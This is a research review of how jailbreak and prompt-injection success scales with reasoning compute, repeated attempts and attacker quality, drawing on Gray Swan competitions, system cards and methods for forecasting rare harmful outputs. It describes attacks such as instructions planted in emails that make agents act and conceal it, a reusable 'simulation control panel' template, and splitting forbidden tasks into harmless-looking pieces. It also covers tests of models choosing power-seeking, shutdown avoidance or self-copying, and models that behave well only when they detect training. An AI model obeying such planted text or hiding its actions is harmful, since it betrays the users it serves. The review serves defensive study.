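Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people, who did not know its reasoning level, attack o1-preview. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

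| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers had to do roughly twice as much work at the highest level of defender compute as at the lowest, but the amount was about the same across the middle three levels. With only 20 successes per level, small differences mean little. People still broke the model at every level, so the results on arithmetic tasks do not carry over directly to human jailbreakers.

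### When the attacker can see the reasoning

In those experiments, an attack succeeded only if it changed the final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues also checked the reasoning in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model used up its budget, they made it answer, and when it stopped early, they added "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

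Judged only by the models' final answers, the results resembled OpenAI's. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts told the models to resist such attacks, and longer reasoning seems to have helped them follow those instructions. Extra reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests.

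The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful content in the reasoning. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

They explain this by treating each reasoning token as another attempt in the formula for repeated attempts, so the defender's extra compute in effect gives the attacker more tries. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

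How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Secrets and dangerous instructions do harm as soon as they appear in visible reasoning, but an injected instruction usually does harm only if the model acts on it. Hiding the reasoning removes much of the problem, but attackers can sometimes trick a model into revealing it, and some models can use tools, and so act, while they reason. In a simulation of such tool use, the robustness of one Phi-4 model fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

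### Why the benefit differs between models

Longer reasoning did much less against altered images. Against one set of images, it cut the attack success rate on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Under this hypothesis, a model can use extra compute to follow a safety instruction only if it understands the input well enough to apply the instruction. Extra compute should therefore help more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data.

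The experiment used three related models that answer questions about images. The attacker adjusted the pixels of a picture of a ball until the model called it a cube, and did the same for other objects and properties. The defender added a correct description to the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. The table gives the average number of optimization steps the attacker needed when large changes to the pixels were allowed.

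| Model | Earlier training against image attacks | No description | Given once | Given five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The extensively trained model gained by far the most. The lightly trained model also benefited, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2, when the changes to the pixels were smaller and closer to what it had trained on.

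Repeating a descriptive sentence in the prompt is a crude substitute for reasoning, and the strongest model got most of its gain from the first copy. A test on a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model addresses the original question more directly. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens significantly improved its accuracy on attacked images, but only after McDonald and colleagues had adversarially trained the part that processes images. This suggests that developers should not treat training and reasoning as substitutes, because how much reasoning helps can depend on the training. Most of the evidence comes from images and small models, and it may not apply in the same way to text jailbreaks.

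### Tests on newer reasoning models

Reasoning seems to help most when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the information about a harmful goal across a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning but improved the share of safe responses by less than half as much as going from low to medium.

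When the harm is easier to see, the decision whether to refuse may come before the reasoning starts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. A simple classifier given a model's internal state at the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

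Ri and colleagues also compared responses with reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority verdict. Where verdicts changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-OSS refused more of both, while the other three complied more often with both. A developer who measured only attack success could mistake a general increase in refusals for better judgment.

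Attackers can also target the reasoning process. On the gpt-oss models, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports two such attacks with success rates above 85% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. *RAPO* (2026) found that as attacks became more complex, models spent a smaller share of their reasoning on safety and the attacks succeeded more often. Reasoning length is therefore a poor measure of defensive effort, since a model may spend most of its reasoning on the attacker's task. Reasoning models can still have an advantage in long conversations. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found that most of nine frontier reasoning models withstood pressure over several turns better than ordinary models did, although misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

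Results for commercial agents are also mixed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a success rate of 31.5% per attempt for prompt injection in a browser, with reasoning on and no added safeguards. Safeguards cut this to 0.5%, and with reasoning off it was zero in all 129 test environments. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of another Anthropic system card, reports that for agents that operate a computer, extended reasoning lowered the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 14.4% to 12.0% but made almost no difference on Claude Mythos Preview, where it was about 0.4% either way.

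Longer reasoning may also do little to prevent behavior planted during training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), attacks that taught models to insert advertisements succeeded about 80% of the time, regardless of the reasoning budget.

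## Public competitions and tests of deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose the attack in advance and ran it in a laboratory. A public competition lets people invent their own attacks, watch how a model responds and reuse whatever works. Recent competitions have mostly targeted agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account, a web browser or a code repository. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because anything they read may contain hidden instructions.

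### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long competition in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. In each of the 44 scenarios, an agent had simulated tools and a policy to follow, and participants tried to make it commit a specific violation. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14 years old, and participants had to get it to buy a gun. Participants could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read, and they didn't know which model they were attacking.

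More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports a success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Participants caused every targeted violation at least once on every model, so the success rate by behavior is 100%. Only the 3.4% resembles the per-attempt probability p, though it is an average over very different people, models and scenarios.

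Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. The pattern seems to have lasted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content.

The researchers then built a benchmark from the winning attacks. They kept up to five for each combination of behavior and model, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. With one query per behavior, the models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviors. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models, including models that had not been in the competition.

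That is much faster than best-of-N sampling, where Hughes and colleagues needed 100 attempts per request to succeed on 49% of requests to GPT-4o. Success comes faster here because a single query is already likely to work. If each query has a 40% chance of success, at least one of ten independent queries will succeed 99.4% of the time. But the single-query rate is high because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already beaten some model, and the ten queries don't include the 1.8 million attempts that went into finding those attacks.

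### The 2026 competition on planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan competition, in which participants could attack only through planted instructions. The competition had 18 scenarios with agents that use tools such as email or shopping, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models.

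Success was harder to achieve than in 2025. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and then write a final message that gave the user no sign of it. In one of them, the attacker controlled a marketing email and had to use its text to make the assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In other ways the rules favored the attacker, who saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround their models.

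Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold gap. They succeeded at least once on 13 of the 37 behaviors with Opus 4.5 and on all 37 with Gemini, a gap of less than threefold. For a company choosing between these models, the rate per attempt matters more if its agent will face only occasional attacks, and the number of behaviors matters more if attackers will keep trying.

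The published rates are also lower because they count an attack only if the model's final message shows no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action on about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check on the final message. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed, so it took the harmful action about four times as often as its published rate, or on roughly 2% of attempts.

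### Why a competition is not independent sampling

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is consistent with the flattening curves in best-of-N experiments, because those curves show how many requests have broken at least once. Breaking the same behavior again adds to the number of successes without adding to the number of broken behaviors. Even an attacker repeating one prompt with a fixed success probability p would produce a straight line of successes.

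The success rate per attempt also depends on when people stop. Suppose a participant attacks two behaviors and leaves each one after the first success. If one breaks on half of all attempts and the other on one in 1,000, the first successes take 2 and 1,000 attempts on average. That makes two successes in about 1,002 attempts, or 0.2%, although the average of the two probabilities is about 25%. Prizes can raise the rate by giving people a reason to repeat easy attacks, as in the 2025 competition, which rewarded total successes as well as first breaks.

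Successes also cluster because participants reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical winning attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked on 21 of the 41 behaviors and on nine models. For several models, successes came faster for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a reusable strategy. The paper gives a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for success on tool-using agents, but an interval that narrow treats the attempts as independent. If one more or one fewer person had thought of a template like the simulation one, the rate could have changed by far more than the interval's width.

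Participants varied widely in skill. A few had a disproportionate influence on the results, and four of the five reusable attack templates that the researchers identified each contained attacks from only one person. The average participant's success rate is therefore a poor measure of what the best attackers can do.

Successful attacks that people wrote were more likely to succeed when repeated than those made by random alterations. When Gray Swan reran winning attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, whereas Hughes and colleagues had a 30% success rate when they re-sent successful text prompts. Half is still low enough that running each attack only once can easily give the wrong result about whether it works.

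Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Working against the most robust model can therefore produce attacks that succeed on many others, but practicing on a weak model may be poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

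### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it reports its tests of new models, give attack success at several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports Gray Swan's tests of models on 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's recent competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. The first row of the table is an older result for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. It is not directly comparable with the other rows because it used an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The last column shows what the final measured figure would be if every attempt on every scenario had the same chance of success.

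| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | If all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 | 1% |

After 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, 37% of the cases remained unbroken, whereas less than 1% would have if all cases had been equally easy to break. Some cases are harder to break than others, which also slows best-of-N sampling. Fitting the power law in −log(ASR) to neighboring points gives an exponent of 0.45 from 1 to 10 attempts and 0.37 from 10 to 100, both within the range from Hughes and colleagues' data. This agreement is weak evidence, since many curves can fit three points.

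For Fable 5.1, success grew almost exactly in proportion to attempts, but all of the model's figures are based on five successes in 7,124 runs. That is too few to tell whether growth would remain proportional at 100 or 1,000 attempts.

More attempts can also separate models that look the same at one attempt. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives attack success rates near 0.1% at one attempt both with and without extended reasoning. At 100 attempts, the rates were 6.1% with it and 4.8% without. When models are already far apart, the change in the gap depends on how it is measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% at 15, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5. The ratio fell from about 15 to 10, while the difference grew from about 3 percentage points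 to 18.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. Anthropic publishes them about its competitors, although Gray Swan ran the September benchmark, and the other companies' public systems may have included extra safeguards. A model that took part in a competition does worse on the attacks from it, because people wrote many of them for that model, so the September card leaves such models out. The results also depend on the set of attacks. Between July and September, success against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test began to include some of the product's safety filters. A model may also act more carefully because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company has hardly estimated the size of this effect.

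Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. A year earlier, the attacks in that benchmark had broken most models within ten queries. This is progress against known attacks, but the scores don't measure how the models would do against new ones.

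### Attackers that adapt to the test

Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade trains on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gets 200 attempts per scenario against the newest ones. The test deliberately favors the attacker, since a real attacker could rarely practice on the exact situation.

The July card shows that successful attacks were spread unevenly across scenarios. Shade succeeded on 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning, or about 45 out of 8,000. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, it should have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in 13. In a similar test with agents operating a computer, about 15 of 2,800 attempts worked, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The average success rate was 0.54%, but it was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero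 in the others.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did far worse in that setting. VentureBeat reports that single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of breaking on each attempt, 200 attempts would have broken all of them. In a coding environment, 200 attempts on the same model all failed.

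For the September card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts each. Reasoning was on, and there was no special protection against injection.

| Model | Earlier Shade, attempts | Earlier Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
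|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 was the second most robust model against the earlier attacker and the least robust against the stronger one. Both tests used the same number of attempts, so the whole change comes from the quality of the attacks. For Sonnet 5, better training of the attacker raised success per attempt about 65-fold. Even a careful extrapolation from the earlier attacker's curve would not have predicted this.

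How much a defense helps also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic uses probes that inspect the results of each tool call and flag likely injections. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts only fell from 38 to 36. The probes therefore reduce the risk from a single malicious file more than fourfold, but do little to stop an attacker who can try 200 times.

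Other protections did better. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In Anthropic's browser test, none of the attacks written by professional red-teamers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 3% of similar scenarios.

The tests also found a weakness in how the product combines its parts, which testing either the model or the classifier alone would have missed. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the request can be sent from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it rather than through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

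### Expert hours

When people search for jailbreaks by hand, working time can be a better measure of effort than the number of attempts. Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a 42-fold increase. Few defenses in the laboratory comparisons increased an attacker's effort by that much.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a longer search that found no universal jailbreak. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to get it to reproduce attacks on known software vulnerabilities. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, 74 hours without finding one rules out an average search time below about 25 hours, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to these testers and their methods. It doesn't extend the trend that Davies described, because the models and the testers were different.

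The testers sent about 88 requests an hour. At that pace, they would send about 600 in 7 hours, while an automated best-of-N run makes up to 10,000 attempts on each request. Expert labor is therefore worthwhile only if it produces much better attempts, as it did in FAR.AI's comparison of expert and random prompts.

Attackers can also get help with a forbidden task without finding a jailbreak, and a count of hours to a universal jailbreak would not include this help. In ten of their sessions, the Trajectory Labs testers split the forbidden task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, which Fable 5.1 was allowed to answer. In four of these sessions they produced a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, so the gain for an attacker may be small.

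### What failed attempts cost

Competition entrants lose only time when an attack fails. Outside a competition, a provider can limit how fast a customer sends requests, or suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious ones. Anthropic says its tests with 200 attempts are more permissive than real conditions, partly because attackers are more likely to be detected in real conditions.

A rate limit mostly causes delay. At one attempt per minute, 10,000 attempts take a week, which would discourage an impatient attacker but not a patient one. Suspensions matter more. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that it gets the account suspended. When both are small, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is about

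p / (p + q)

If one attempt in 50 leads to a suspension (q = 2%), an attack with p = 0.5% succeeds on about 20% of accounts, so the attacker needs five accounts on average. With p = 0.01%, the attacker needs about 200, and with p = 50%, hardly more than one. Suspensions therefore most hinder methods like best-of-N sampling, which depend on many failed attempts, and do little against someone who already has a prompt that works. The value of q is invented, and a real one would change as the provider learned what to look for.

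Prompt injection partly avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't need an account with the provider. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and get one attempt at each recipient's agent. At the one-attempt rates in Anthropic's two cards, a thousand such emails would compromise about 31 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and probably no more than one or two running Fable 5.1. Those rates come from attacks that Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models, so an ordinary attacker would do worse. A mail filter is also much more likely to recognize a message that arrives a thousand times.

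Developers testing their own models do not face suspensions or rate limits. They can make as many failed attempts as their computing budget allows, which gives them an advantage over outsiders in any search that requires many attempts.

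## Forecasts of rare behavior from small tests

A model's users will send far more prompts than its developer tests before release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while the ten billion prompts that the most popular systems receive within days would include about a hundred.

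A test that records only whether each response was harmful gives little information about such prompts. If 1,000 queries produce no failures, the most dangerous query might have had a 1 in 5 chance of producing one, or a 1 in 5 billion chance. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, which shows how likely it was to produce a failure. Their method extrapolates from a small set of different queries to a much larger one, whereas Hughes and colleagues extrapolated over repeated attempts at the same requests.

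### A line through the ten riskiest queries

The method has four steps:

1. Draw test queries from the distribution expected in deployment, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the forecast is the score at which the line reaches a share of 1 in 100,000.

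The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this type. They argue by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls as a power law in the compute used. Picking the riskiest of many queries is also a kind of optimization, so it may follow a similar law. This makes the assumption plausible, but the main support for it is how well the forecasts work.

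If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the straight line means that

−log Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has p = 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has p = 1 in a million. The tenth riskiest of 1,000 approximates the riskiest of 100, so in base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 6 at n = 100 to 4 at n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q by 2/3. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have p ≈ 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a billion about 45%.

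Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once. These can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have p = 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behavior frequency at a 50% threshold is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

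Small errors change some of these forecasts much more than others. In the example with 1,000 test queries, the line reaches p = 50% at about one query in 2.4 billion. If the tenth riskiest query had p = 1 in 320,000 instead of 1 in a million, the line would be flatter and reach 50% only at about one query in 130 billion. The forecast for the riskiest of a billion queries would change far less, from 45% to 26%.

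### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. In most tests, p was the probability that the target model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which Jones and colleagues could compute exactly with a single pass through the model. They split the queries into small test sets and large simulated deployments to check each forecast against the true value.

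Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. In most of these errors, the forecast and true probabilities were both tiny, and the average difference was below 2 percentage points.

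For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p, using all the test queries instead of the riskiest ten. This fit underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates matter more for safety because they can lead a developer to release a model that needs more work. The table gives average errors as factors, so 6 means a typical forecast was six times too high or too low.

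| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 50 | 250 |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous substances, 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances, 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 11 | 13,000 |

The log-normal fit does badly on behavior frequency because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which carry little information about the riskiest ones. The straight-line fit uses only ten queries, so much of its error is due to chance. Averaging its forecasts over many test sets roughly halved its error on behavior frequency, measured in powers of ten.

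A model can phrase useful instructions in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor estimate of the probability that the model gives such instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses to each query and checking them for a key term. Forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When a deployment query had a probability above 50% but no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

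This version of the method samples 100 responses to each of 1,000 test queries, which takes 100,000 target calls, ten times as many as sending 10,000 deployment queries once each. It saves testing only if the forecast covers far more than 10,000 deployment queries, or if the tester can estimate p with fewer calls. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of calls by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the top ten.

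### Power-seeking and the choice of attacker

Jones and colleagues also forecast misbehavior that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option. Of the 107 questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown, and 33 about copying itself or important information elsewhere. For each system prompt, p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

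The worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most to a tester, where the model never favored the misaligned option during the test, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one score. An answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with real tools.

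The forecasts can also help a developer decide how to spend a red-teaming budget, the compute set aside for attacking its own model. In one experiment, a developer could have either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the attacks. One Sonnet query cost as much as 10 to 100 Haiku queries, depending on the setting. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When one option produced more than 100 times the risk of the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet's queries were riskier and their risk grew faster as their number increased, but the forecast correctly favored ten times as many queries from Haiku.

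This gain is modest, but the forecasts are most useful where a wrong choice would have the worst consequences. The forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew the further they extended.

### Two assumptions behind the line

Such a forecast assumes that the test queries represent the deployment and that the tail of the risk scores is smooth enough for the line to continue. Schwarzer and Niekum studied what happens when either assumption fails.

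They separate the forecast error into several parts. One is noise from the choice of test queries. The method treats the top score among 1,000 queries as one that about 1 query in 1,000 exceeds, but on a logarithmic scale the true share is smaller on average. This makes the forecasts too high, which may explain the pattern Jones and colleagues noticed. Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

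The most dangerous error occurs when the deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model instructed never to reveal a password. Most prompts used ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% contained text optimized with GCG. A test of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including an optimized one, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance. If the test includes none, the forecast line describes the templates well but is far too low for the deployment, even though both sets come from the same distribution.

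The same problem can occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

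Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its risk scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's other responses. In an early version without safeguards, however, the forecast became more accurate partly because the model became worse, with its highest chance of leaking the password rising from about 11% to over 50%. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

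Neither assumption is safe when someone is trying to defeat the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers that adapt to the model, such as Gray Swan's Shade. An imitator with a rare trigger can also break the second assumption, because its scores on ordinary queries need not rise gradually toward failure. The experiments by Jones and colleagues extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a billion queries from users is a million times as many as a thousand test queries.

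### Making the rare output common

A tester can also avoid extrapolation through importance sampling, which means producing the rare output more often and then correcting the estimate to account for this. Suppose one input in a million produces a certain output, and the tester samples these inputs 100,000 times as often. About 100 of 1,000 samples will then produce the output. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a success, so the estimate is still about one in a million. Direct sampling would need about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the output even once.

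This correction makes importance sampling more informative than ordinary red-teaming. A successful jailbreak shows that a failure is possible, but not how often users would cause it. If testers know how much more likely the search made each prompt, they can also use the search to estimate that rate.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't need to find a failure. They used both to estimate how often a random input would make a very small language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

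The other method extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these pairs that would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but both methods did better than direct sampling.

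Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods based on activations, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the behavior. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives one particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. They also suggest using such methods on a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. The tester would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to include every situation the model might encounter, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic action without finding the situation that causes it. Nobody has shown that this works on a large model, and Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single tokens.

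Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both methods on the same kind of small model. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The activation method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts of the activations can still depend on each other. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and a tester can measure each step with a few hundred samples. This alternative had less bias than the activation method on two of the three models and about the same on the third. A tester who considers underestimates much worse than overestimates might still prefer the activation method.

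### From single tokens to whole responses

Importance sampling also works on complete responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They sample responses from this copy and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including a single example.

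They also measured how much testers miss by sampling only one response per query. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once at temperature 0, and gave at least one harmful response to 74% when asked each one 10,000 times at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automatic judge graded the responses, so some of those counted as harmful may not have been.

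Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about belittling people, the estimated chance of a harmful response from the Phi-4 model rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test set with only one version of each request can therefore miss most of the risk from that request.

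Forecasts based on 30% of the paraphrased queries accurately predicted how risky the worst of the remaining 70% would be. The split was random, so most requests probably appeared in both parts, worded differently. A real deployment would include entirely new requests, which are harder to predict.

When failures follow a pattern, a tester can learn where to sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for benchmarks on which models almost never make mistakes. It estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 100 million queries for the same precision at the lower rate.

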